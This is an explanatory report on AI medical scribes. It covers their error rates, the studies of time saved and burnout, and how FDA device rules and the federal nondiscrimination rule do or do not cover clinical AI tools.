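Fox's sampled checks suggest that clinicians usually recognise an error once someone points it out. Both clinicians accepted nearly every flagged item as a real error, including all 13 that the AI reviewers had rejected. They may have been too willing to agree, but the result fits the idea that the hard part is finding errors in fluent text.

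A rough calculation shows why the catch rate matters. Suppose that a doctor sees 20 patients a day and that 31% of the drafts contain an error, as in Fox's test:

20 × 0.31 = about 6 faulty drafts a day

If the doctor fixes four out of five faulty notes, about one a day still enters the record, or more than 200 in a working year. If the doctor fixes only one in four, nearly five a day get through. Both catch rates are hypothetical because no one has established the real one, and the error rate comes from simulated visits.

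In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, clinicians repeatedly mentioned substantial editing and proofreading, which sometimes cancelled out the time the software had saved them. A clinician who trusts the software will be tempted to check less, especially after a long run of good drafts. An error that appears once in 50 notes may be easier to miss than one that appears every day.

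### How an uncaught error spreads

In one of Fox's examples, a clinician told a patient that reception would arrange an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but the scribe recorded the ECG as done that day. If the clinician signs that note, the receptionist may see no reason to book the test. At the next visit, another doctor may assume that someone has checked the result and found nothing wrong. The patient might ask about the test, but only if they remember that they still need it.

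Clinicians who later treat the patient may also copy the mistake into their own notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study of hospital records in which between 54% and 78% of the text duplicated earlier notes. A false statement that appears in five notes looks better supported than one that appears once, even when all five have the same source. Medical coders also use notes to turn visits into insurance claims, and GAO warned that inaccurate notes could lead insurers to overpay or underpay providers.

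An omission can do similar harm even if nobody repeats it. If the scribe leaves out an aspirin allergy, a later doctor may assume the patient has none. Brunner's specialists reported something worse, a note that listed "none" under allergies when nobody had asked. A doctor might ask the patient about allergies if the field is empty, but probably won't if it says "none".

The original recording would settle many of these doubts. However, GAO found that some scribes may not store recordings or transcripts. Deleting them protects patients' privacy, but a doctor who suspects an error a month later then has only the note and their own memory.

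### What vendors monitor

Abridge says it evaluates its scribes at every stage of deployment and tests them against earlier versions. Davis Liang, its director of applied science, told KFF Health News that once a model is in use, the company monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments about note quality.

These signals help find problems that clinicians notice. If an update starts to garble a common drug name, many doctors will correct it the same day, and Abridge should see the edits. Written comments can explain what went wrong. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, also used clinicians' feedback to look for safety risks in a scribe already in use, since most earlier research relied on simulations.

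But clinicians can't edit or report an error they haven't noticed. If the doctor signs the note with the false ECG unchanged, Abridge receives the same signal it would for a perfect note. The number of edits could fall because the software has improved or because clinicians have stopped reading closely, and it could rise because there are more errors or only because a new group of doctors prefers shorter sentences. Boyer's corrections would presumably show up in the data, but if a therapist gave up on the scribe and wrote the notes by hand, the company would have no edits to count.

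Star ratings have the same weakness. A doctor can give five stars to a clear, well-organised note without noticing that it omits an allergy. In Taylor's study, physicians formally assessed only 356 of the 7,545 notes they wrote with the scribe's help, or 4.7%. Voluntary ratings in ordinary use may cover a different share, but they will still depend on who responds.

Testing a new model against an earlier version can show that it is better, but not that either is good enough, because both might miss the same facts. The result also depends on what the company counts as an error. Fox and colleagues give the example of another vendor that published a score of 90.2% for capturing information and counted a missing fact as a defect only if the fact was major or critical.

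Busy doctors don't have time to compare every note with its transcript, but vendors could have a second AI model do it. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox's study, such models were good at detecting added or altered content but little better than chance at detecting omissions. The two best methods first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked the note for each one. One caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the good ones. The other caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

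Checking a note against the transcript also can't reveal information missing from the transcript. The note on Boyer's manic patient would pass this check because every word in it would match.

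## What AI note-taking does for clinicians in real use

Hospitals buy AI scribes mainly to save clinicians' time and reduce burnout. Studies in working clinics have found real but mostly small time savings. Clinicians also report less burnout fairly consistently, but they always know whether they have the software, which could influence their answers.

### The five-hospital study

KFF Health News wrote that the heaviest users of AI scribes saved more than half an hour a day after a year. It cited *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, an April 2026 study by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). The study followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems: 1,809 who received access to a scribe and 6,772 in the same specialties who did not. The systems used Abridge, Ambience or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, and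 all had Epic's record software, which logs the time clinicians spend in it.

The researchers measured how each adopter's time changed after getting the scribe, then subtracted the change among clinicians without one over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for fixed differences between clinicians, such as typing speed, and for trends that affect everyone. It can't account for other changes that occur only among adopters, such as a decision to write shorter notes from the day they get the scribe.

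For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, clinicians who adopted AI note-taking spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. They also worked 3.1 fewer minutes outside scheduled hours, but that difference could be due to chance. Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes on documentation, while surgical specialists saved 7.0.

In its press release, Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, the hospital system that co-led the study called these "daily reductions". That is true only of clinicians who see patients all day, and many academic doctors don't. Adopters averaged about 28 visits a week before they got the scribe. If each visit takes half an hour, that makes 14 scheduled hours, and the documentation saving is:

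16.0 × 14 ÷ 8 = 28 minutes a week

Part of the estimated saving also comes from the comparison group getting slower. In the raw averages, adopters' documentation time fell by about seven minutes per eight patient hours, while the comparison group's rose by about seven. Those averages include some months before individual adopters got their scribes, so they don't match the main estimate exactly. But the estimate assumes that adopters would also have slowed down without scribes.

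### Why heavy users may differ

Clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation per eight patient hours, close to the half hour in the KFF article. KFF may have relied on a finer breakdown of users or on the later months, when far fewer clinicians remained in the data. Rotenstein and colleagues consider their estimates most robust for the first five months after adoption.

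At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, and those who had one generally chose how often to use it. Doctors who get good drafts will probably keep using the software, and those who have to correct them, as Paul Boyer does, may stop. Heavy users also had more time to save, because before adoption they spent 7.9 hours in the record system per eight hours of patient care, compared with 7.1 for lighter users, and saw about three more patients a week.

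Rotenstein told TechTarget that "the more you use an AI scribe, the greater benefit you get". Savings did rise with use, but this could be either because using a scribe more increases the benefit or because the people who benefit most use scribes most. A hospital that pressed reluctant clinicians to use theirs more often might therefore not see the same gain.

The press release also says that only 32% of users were heavy users. That figure treats 452 adopters with unknown levels of use as light users. Among adopters whose level of use was known, 577 of 1,357 (43%) were heavy users.

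Several of the study's authors work at Mass General Brigham, which was invested in Abridge during the study. The results were modest, so there is little sign that the investment influenced them.

### The randomised trials

Two trials published in *NEJM AI* in November 2025 reduce the self-selection problem by assigning scribes at random. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial at UCLA Health in Los Angeles. Afshar and Baumann led the other at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, and described it in a talk, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

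| | UCLA Health | UW Health |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 238 physicians in 14 specialties | 66 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners |
| Scribes | DAX Copilot for one group, Nabla for another | Abridge |
| Comparison | A third group without a scribe | Clinicians still waiting for theirs |
| Length | Two months | 24 weeks |
| Use | 33.5% of visits with DAX, 29.5% with Nabla | 38% of all notes written during the trial |
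| Time on notes | Nabla 9.5% less; DAX 1.7% less, which could be chance | 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less a day |
| Change in exhaustion score | DAX −0.32, Nabla −0.23, on a scale from 0 to 4 | −0.44, on a scale from 1 to 5 that also covers detachment |

The UCLA percentages cover all of a physician's notes, but the physicians used their scribes in only about a third of visits, so the time saved in those visits may have been considerably greater. The preprint *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* also reports that Nabla users spent 7.8% less time on notes than DAX users, but the evidence for that difference was borderline.

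Both UCLA groups improved by nearly three points on a 40-point scale of burnout and working conditions. In the Nabla group, the improvements in exhaustion and in a separate measure of workload could have been due to chance. Lukac and colleagues called for larger trials to confirm all the burnout results.

The trial recorded one mild adverse event. Physicians used a five-point scale to rate how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies. The averages, 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, correspond to "occasionally". These ratings include only errors that physicians noticed.

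At UW Health, clinicians started using the AI scribe in three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The share of clinicians with high exhaustion was 56.1% without the scribe and 35.4% with it. Professional fulfilment, the trial's other main measure, rose by 0.14 points, too little to count as a clear improvement.

The UW team first found that after-hours work fell by half an hour a day. When the researchers removed the top 3% of daily observations, the reduction shrank to 0.19 hours, or about 11 minutes, and was no longer statistically significant, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. UW Health claimed in its press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, that the scribe reduced documentation time by 30 minutes a day. That figure is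 closer to the initial after-hours estimate than to the 22 minutes saved on notes.

In a newer trial, *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), doctors used two products in turn. Both reduced burnout, but one saved more time and doctors were more satisfied with it. UCLA's trial also suggested a difference between products, so a hospital can't assume that the scribe it uses will save as much time as another company's.

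Participants' hopes that the scribe would help may explain some of the improvement in burnout. Everyone given a scribe in these trials knew they had one, and UW Health enrolled only people willing to use one. But the benefit at UW Health did not noticeably fade over time, whereas it probably would have if novelty were the whole explanation. The researchers interviewed ten participants afterwards, and nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if UW Health took the scribe away.

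### Before-and-after studies

Studies without random assignment often report larger gains. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, time in notes fell by 20.4% per appointment, roughly double or more what the larger studies found, and after-hours work fell by 30%. One physician in that study reported saving 15 minutes a day, while another called the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated". *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that after-hours work there fell by up to 16.6%, which is the best result, not the average.

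The best-known burnout figure comes from *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025), in which the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after they started using a scribe. But only 272 of the 451 participants completed both surveys, and 194 provided the burnout data. If people who disliked the scribe were less likely to answer the second survey, the fall looks larger than it was. Clinicians may also sign up when they are especially overworked, and some would have recovered anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* therefore treats this kind of result as less certain than results from the trials.

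Pooling the studies doesn't solve these problems. *Beyond Time Saved* describes a meta-analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, but the results varied widely and the studies were generally of low quality. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* combined two studies of how mentally demanding clinicians found their work, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a large improvement or a worsening.

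The evidence on after-hours work is especially inconsistent. Besides the JAMA and UW results, *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a study that matched 99 DAX users with similar colleagues. The users saved about 46 seconds per patient on documentation but spent significantly more time in the record system after hours. They may have put off reviewing notes until the evening.

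Clinicians feel less exhausted with scribes, even though scribes save them little time. Rebecca Mishuris, the JAMA study's senior author, said that the time savings were unlikely to explain the whole change in burnout. Doctors may prefer talking to patients without typing. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026) describes a study in Singapore in which observers timed nine clinicians in 169 consultations. With the scribe, the clinicians made eye contact 77.1% of the time, up from 69.6%. They spent 4.5 minutes on documentation instead of 5.3, but the total time per patient did not clearly change.

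### When a scribe costs time

The effect on a clinician's day is a simple sum:

minutes gained = minutes saved per note × notes per day − extra minutes spent correcting

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* cites a before-and-after study of 332 physicians who used Abridge. Their time per note fell by an average of 57 seconds, from 5.1 minutes to 4.2. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would therefore save:

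57 seconds × 20 = 19 minutes

The software's logs of time in notes already include ordinary editing, so only correction time beyond what the logged physicians spent reduces the saving. If a doctor with 20 notes a day spends one more minute on each looking for missing facts, the extra 20 minutes exceed the 19 minutes saved. At the same saving per note, a therapist with eight sessions would save less than eight minutes, and rewriting one bad draft could easily take longer.

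Careful checking could therefore use up all the time saved, and a study that measures only time will count skipped checks as a benefit. In the Australian pilot *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, clinicians accepted 58% of the scribe's drafts unchanged. Some of those drafts were presumably fine, but simulated tests suggest others contained errors. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family doctors, found that the doctors spent "nontrivial time" tidying up the scribes' output.

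Human scribes seem to save more time than AI scribes, at least in emergency departments. Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* reported on more than 198,000 visits at four sites. AI scribes reduced median documentation time by 1.6 minutes per note, and human scribes reduced it by 3.3 minutes. In a smaller emergency pilot described in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in adult patients' notes when using the AI scribe Abridge and 1.8 minutes when working with a human scribe. But hospitals can't always find or afford human scribes, so for many doctors the alternative to an AI scribe is typing the notes themselves.

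### Who gets the saved time

Boyer told KFF Health News that he could mostly ignore his AI scribe for the moment. He worried that managers would plan his job around the expected savings and schedule more patients, which would also leave him with more notes to correct. Vincent Staupe, a Kaiser Permanente spokesperson, replied that the company does not require its clinicians to use AI.

Boyer's concern about scheduling still applies. Managers could give every therapist more patients because the average therapist saves time, and therapists who declined the scribe would then have the extra work without the help.

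So far, scribes have had little effect on the number of visits. In the JAMA study, adopters gained 0.49 visits a week relative to their colleagues, and heavy users gained about one. The raw averages fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 visits a week among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others. In the emergency department study, hourly productivity did not increase with either kind of scribe.

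These findings are only partly reassuring for Boyer. None of the five systems in the JAMA study required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe, so the study can't show what happens when managers require it. It does suggest that managers would be unwise to expect many extra visits. By the calculation above, the average adopter saved about 28 minutes a week, enough for roughly one more half-hour visit if none of the time went to other work.

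The financial gain was also small. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that each adopter brought in an extra $167 a month at Medicare's rates. They suggested that the money came from additional visits and from billing more visits at levels 4 and 5, the highest-paid categories. An extra 0.49 visits a week is about 2.1 a month, which works out to about $79 per extra visit. Medicare pays roughly that much for a routine office visit, so the extra visits could account for most of the gain.

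Higher billing codes still matter because patients and insurers pay for them. A higher code is correct if the doctor did complex work and previously failed to document it, but wrong if the scribe recorded an examination that never took place. At UW Health, professional coders checked the diagnosis codes in a sample of 6,110 notes and scored the AI-drafted notes higher, at 6.87 out of 10 against 5.94. But they checked only whether the codes matched the notes, so an invented diagnosis could still score well if it was coded correctly.

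UW Health has saved money by replacing human scribes with AI. Afshar and Baumann reported that the number of its clinicians using virtual scribes, who are people working remotely, fell from 250 to 35, and that costs fell by $4.4 million. The hospital system has used some of the savings to pay for the AI scribe.

### How many clinicians use scribes

In the JAMA study, 21% of the clinicians had received access to an AI scribe by August 2025. The share ranged from 7% at Mass General Brigham to 64% at Yale New Haven, where the sample was only 121 people. The 21% figure is not a national adoption rate, because the researchers chose health systems that already offered scribes and counted anyone with access as an adopter.

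Use can also vary widely within a hospital. Physicians used an AI scribe in 4.3% of the 198,000 emergency visits. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes another emergency department where the figure was 11.2%, and a tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of the visits in which a scribe was used. Afshar and Baumann reported in January 2026 that 556 clinicians at UW Health, where the trial led to a wider rollout, had the scribe and used it for 64.2% of suitable notes. UW Health says it has about 800 users.

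### Harm to patients

None of these researchers set out to measure whether scribes harm patients. Rotenstein and colleagues recorded time, visits and revenue, but not errors. The UW team had an AI model score 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of five for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. But AI models are poor at noticing omissions, so the thoroughness score is weak evidence that the notes included everything important.

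The single mild adverse event in UCLA's trial is encouraging, but the trial was too small to detect rare harm. Its physicians used a scribe in about 15,250 visits. Even if none of those patients suffered serious harm, a standard statistical rule for events not yet observed implies that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 15,250, or about 1 in 5,000. The trial might also have missed some harm, since a patient who receives the wrong treatment months later because of a false note may never trace the error to the scribe.

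By January 2026, UW Health's AI scribe had drafted 208,447 notes. If 1 in 10,000 of them had led to serious harm, there would have been about 20 cases. At that rate, a trial the size of UCLA's would have had roughly a one in five chance of recording none.

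## Which clinical AI the FDA and civil-rights rules still cover

Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC defended the end of the model cards partly by saying that the safety of algorithms belongs to the FDA and to the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. This is a weak reason to drop the cards because those two cover only some of the same tools. The FDA regulates a sepsis alarm as a medical device but does not regulate many long-term risk scores, and the discrimination rule binds hospitals rather than the companies that build the software.

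### When software is a medical device

Federal law defines a medical device by its purpose. The definition, which Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes, covers anything "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease. Software can therefore be a device, and two products that run the same model can differ in legal status. A model that predicts how long patients will stay is administrative software if a company sells it to hospital managers for planning beds, but it is probably a device if the company sells it to doctors for spotting patients who are getting worse.

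The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most low-risk devices go on sale without a review. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually have to show that their device is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, and makers of high-risk devices have to provide evidence for the device itself. The FDA usually publishes a summary of what it reviewed, so a hospital can learn something about a reviewed tool even without a model card.

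The FDA judges each function of a product separately, so one health record system can contain a sepsis alarm that counts as a medical device and hundreds of screens that don't.

### What Congress excluded in 2016

The 21st Century Cures Act took five kinds of software function out of the definition:

- administrative work, such as billing, scheduling appointments and managing stock
- encouraging a healthy lifestyle, with no link to a disease
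- keeping electronic patient records that do the job of a paper chart
- storing, moving or displaying test results without interpreting them
- some decision support for health professionals

The exclusion for patient-record software applies only if the software is certified and the function does not analyse the records to help diagnose or treat disease. Congress seems to have accepted ONC's certification as a partial substitute for device regulation, though the FDA has generally not pursued uncertified record software either. As ONC removes requirements, certification becomes a weaker substitute, but the exclusion stays equally broad.

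Congress set two limits on the exclusion that keeps some decision-support software outside FDA oversight. The exclusion does not apply to software that meets the criteria for the high-risk class. HHS can also issue an order, after public comment, to bring a function back under the FDA if it is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences".

### The four conditions for decision support

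Decision support is exempt only if it meets all four conditions in the Cures Act, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern of repeated measurements from a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or treatment guidelines.
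3. It gives a health professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Under the ban on patterns, a single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two, and it classifies software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration as a device.

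The law exempts decision-support software only if it is for health professionals, so software for patients never qualifies. An app that diabetic patients use to calculate their insulin dose is therefore a medical device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some patient apps.

For AI, the most important condition is that doctors can review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA recommends that developers describe, in plain language, the tool's purpose, intended patients, inputs and general method, the data behind it, and how it performed in tests. Model cards contained similar information. In one FDA example, a company sells software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It reports that the algorithm learned from 100,000 cases at ten sites and summarizes its performance. The FDA still considers the product a device because doctors can't see which facts from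 the patient's record it uses, whether the development and test data were independent, or what drove a particular recommendation.

This gives ONC's argument some support, because a company that tells doctors nothing about its model should lose its exemption and come under FDA oversight. Developers therefore still have a legal reason to disclose. But the FDA's list is a recommendation, and companies may find other ways to meet the condition. Companies also normally decide for themselves whether their products are exempt, without filing anything. A hospital that receives a tool with no explanation can complain to the FDA that it may be an unreviewed device, whereas under HTI-1 it could have expected the card from its record vendor.

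### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA has changed its policy on clinical decision support software more than once. Its 2019 draft guidance proposed leaving lower-risk tools alone, but the final version in 2022 dropped that policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Technology*. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

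The criticism of how the 2022 guidance treated single recommendations had merit. Software that named the one suitable antibiotic was a device, but software that offered a doctor three antibiotics could be exempt. A developer could therefore avoid review by adding two worse options, without making patients any safer.

The FDA issued its revision on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation" and promote innovation. The agency did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) called unusual for changes that were more than minor.

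| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Device | Enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Long-term risk score for a disease | Device | Enforcement discretion in the same circumstances |
| Facts that doctors do not usually discuss with each other or with patients | Generally did not count as medical information | Can count if accepted sources show that they matter to care |
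| Advice for urgent decisions | Device | Device |
| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device | Device |
| Analysis of images or continuous signals | Device | Device |

The new enforcement discretion applies only to tools that meet all the other conditions. The FDA gives examples of where it ends. The agency will not enforce device rules against software that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event, but the rules apply if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It will also not enforce these rules against a tool that estimates a patient's chance of dying within a year of a lung transplant, but they apply to one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and prompt immediate action.

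The revision makes a small change to how the FDA treats risk scores, but it could affect many products because risk scores are one of the main uses of predictive AI in medical records. Some lawyers who advise device companies thought the revision was modest, which is fair as a description of the legal reasoning. *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) called it "more measured than some had anticipated", and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the updates as incremental.

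It also overlaps with HTI-5. A record vendor might supply a model that predicts a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack. In 2025, the FDA's guidance classed that model as a device, and ONC required a model card for it. From 28 December 2026, the vendor will no longer have to provide a card, and the FDA will probably not enforce its rules either. ONC handed responsibility for this kind of tool to the FDA several months after the FDA had relaxed its own oversight. To keep that leniency, the vendor should still explain the basis of the score, but no agency will routinely check that it has.

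The phrase "only one option is clinically appropriate" is also hard to apply. The developer makes that judgement first, and a doctor who sees a single suggestion has less reason to consider alternatives than one who sees a list. However, these products are still legally medical devices, so the FDA could resume enforcing its rules without new legislation.

### Wellness products

On the same day in January, the FDA replaced its 2019 guidance on low-risk wellness products. It said it would not focus its oversight on such products when they measure things like blood glucose or blood pressure, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A company could therefore sell people who want to keep fit a wristband that estimates their blood pressure, but it would need to meet the rules for devices if it sold the wristband to diagnose high blood pressure. The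 FDA would keep regulating medical-grade products, according to Al-Faruque's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (2026).

These are mostly consumer products, and HTI-1 did not require model cards for them, so HTI-5 changed nothing for them. The risk to clinical care is indirect. A patient may show a doctor a month of wristband readings, and the doctor may change a prescription because of them, even though the FDA never checked the wristband's accuracy.

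### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

The FDA wrote its decision-support guidance for software with a definable set of inputs and outputs, but a large language model can receive almost any question and answer it in many ways. On 18 August 2026, the agency's device centre published a discussion paper on products that use such models and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is not draft guidance, and the centre left open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers, according to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

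Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counted 26 questions in the paper. They fall under five subjects:

- how to rate the risk of a product
- how to test it before sale
- how to monitor it afterwards
- how to get information about a model that another company built
- whether AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, need extra checks

The FDA suggests rating risk by both what the software does and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. Software that only gives information is at the low end. Further up is software that directs the clinician towards an action, acts under supervision or acts entirely on its own. A chatbot that explains a rare disease would rate low, and an agent that changed drug doses without anyone's approval would rate very high.

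The ideas for testing resemble a doctor's training. Developers would first put the software through standard tests of medical knowledge and safety, then show that it works in practice. They might test it on past patients' data, have actors play patients, or use "shadow deployment", in which the software runs alongside clinicians without affecting care. MedTech Dive reports that the reason for this approach is that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test in full.

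The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. For generative AI, the trade would depend on the kind of monitoring. The FDA mentions repeating the standard tests and having clinicians review samples of the output, both of which could catch errors that clinicians' edits and star ratings miss.

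Many medical products run on a general model from another company, and the product's maker may know little about how that model works or when it changes. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send it a confidential file, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the file could include model cards. The file would help the FDA's reviewers, but hospitals would not see it.

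The paper's biggest gap is that it does not specify which generative AI products are devices. The FDA wrote that "some or all" of the healthcare uses now spreading may fall outside the focus of its device oversight, so companies that sell scribes and clinical chatbots learned little about whether their products are covered.

Healthcare providers did respond. Three days after the deadline, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that provider groups wanted the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Providers have an interest in shifting liability, but they are right that a hospital can't inspect a model that the product's maker may only license from another company.

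Covington points out that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on medical AI in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Meanwhile, it made policy through decisions on individual products. From 2020, it let some developers agree in advance how they would update their AI, well before it wrote general guidance on the practice. Policy on generative AI may develop the same way, with the first approved products setting the standard.

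### The federal nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, HHS issued a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, that applies the ban specifically to "patient care decision support tools". The rule binds hospitals, other healthcare providers and health insurers, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. It does not bind a software company merely because hospitals use its product.

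Under the regulation, as CustomsMobile (2024) reproduces it, a hospital must make ongoing "reasonable efforts" to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure any of the six characteristics. It must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. Both duties took effect on 1 May 2025.

The regulation does not define reasonable efforts. When HHS issued it, the department said it would judge each case on its facts, including:

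- the hospital's size and resources
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended or had altered it
- whether the developer had supplied information about possible discrimination or about the inputs
- whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools

A large hospital with its own data scientists would therefore have to do more than a rural clinic. For a sepsis model that uses age and sex, the hospital might compare how often the model misses cases in women and men, then adjust the alarm threshold or warn staff about the difference. The clinic might only have to ask the vendor and keep a record of the answer.

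The third factor complicates ONC's argument, because the model cards supplied much of that information. Without a card, a hospital may make a reasonable effort by asking the vendor, get no answer, and still know nothing about the tool. A vendor could even make compliance easier for its customers by telling them less, because it is harder to blame a hospital for ignoring a risk it never learned about.

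The rule also does not ensure that tools are accurate. A hospital could comply fully with section 1557 and keep using a sepsis alert that misses two thirds of cases in every group of patients, because the alert does not discriminate.

Some tools fall outside both regulators' main rules. One example is the University of California San Francisco's model for predicting missed appointments, which led clinics to double-book poorer patients more often. The FDA does not regulate it because scheduling is an administrative function. HHS also said in 2024 that the duties in 92.210 do not cover scheduling tools, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to the hospital. If such a model came with certified record software, the only federal disclosure designed for it was therefore its model card, which HTI-5 removes.

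The nondiscrimination rule was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, in July 2026. HHS's Office for Civil Rights can investigate complaints and ultimately seek to cut off federal funding, but it is unclear how actively it will do so. The American College of Radiology wrote that changed priorities, a reorganisation of the department and the removal of compliance advice from its website had made HHS's intentions less clear.

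President Trump also signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. It tells agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. Biased algorithms usually cause harm this way. The algorithm in the 2019 *Science* study, for example, used cost as a measure of need, but its developers did not set out to deprive Black patients of care. The government could still act against a hospital that used a tool like this, but the order gives it little reason to look for such cases.

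### Five tools under the rules

The table shows how these rules apply to five common kinds of tool. "Built in" means the record vendor supplied the tool as part of its certified software, and "separate" means the hospital bought it from another company.

| Tool | Model card duty until 28 December 2026 | FDA review | Neither? | Reason for its FDA status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Built in: yes. Separate: no | Required under the FDA's guidance | No | It raises an urgent alarm about a specific condition |
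| Image-reading model | Built in: yes. Separate: no | Required | No | It analyses a medical image |
| Scribe that only drafts notes | Built in: unclear. Separate: no | Generally none | Yes, if separate | It documents the visit and is not meant to diagnose or treat |
| Scribe that suggests diagnoses | Built in: yes. Separate: no | Depends on its inputs, its urgency and whether doctors can review the basis | Yes, if separate and exempt | It offers decision support |
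| Chatbot for clinicians' questions | Built in: probably, if it gives recommendations. Separate: no | Generally none for reference questions; possible for advice about a patient | Yes, if separate and exempt | Its status depends on the uses that its maker intends |

ONC's argument works best for sepsis alerts, the example that critics of HTI-5 like to use, because the FDA names sepsis alarms as devices in both versions of its guidance. But the FDA's position did not stop hospitals from relying for years on a model it had not reviewed. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model by 2021, and the FDA did not authorise its first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, until April 2024.

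Image-reading models have had the steadiest oversight. The FDA has long regulated software that checks scans for tumours or bleeding, and the Cures Act did not change that. The end of the model cards matters less for these products, since hospitals often buy them separately and can usually read the FDA's summary.

Scribes that only draft notes are at the other extreme. Ratwani says no federal safeguard vets them, which is correct as far as accuracy goes. Ordinary scribes do not seem to meet the definition of a device, because their makers sell them for paperwork. Section 1557 still prohibits a hospital from discriminating through its use of a scribe, for example if the software garbled the speech of patients with foreign accents, so they got worse care. But no one has to test for that before the scribe goes on sale. The duty to identify risky inputs might not apply either, since a voice recording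 is not obviously a measure of national origin.

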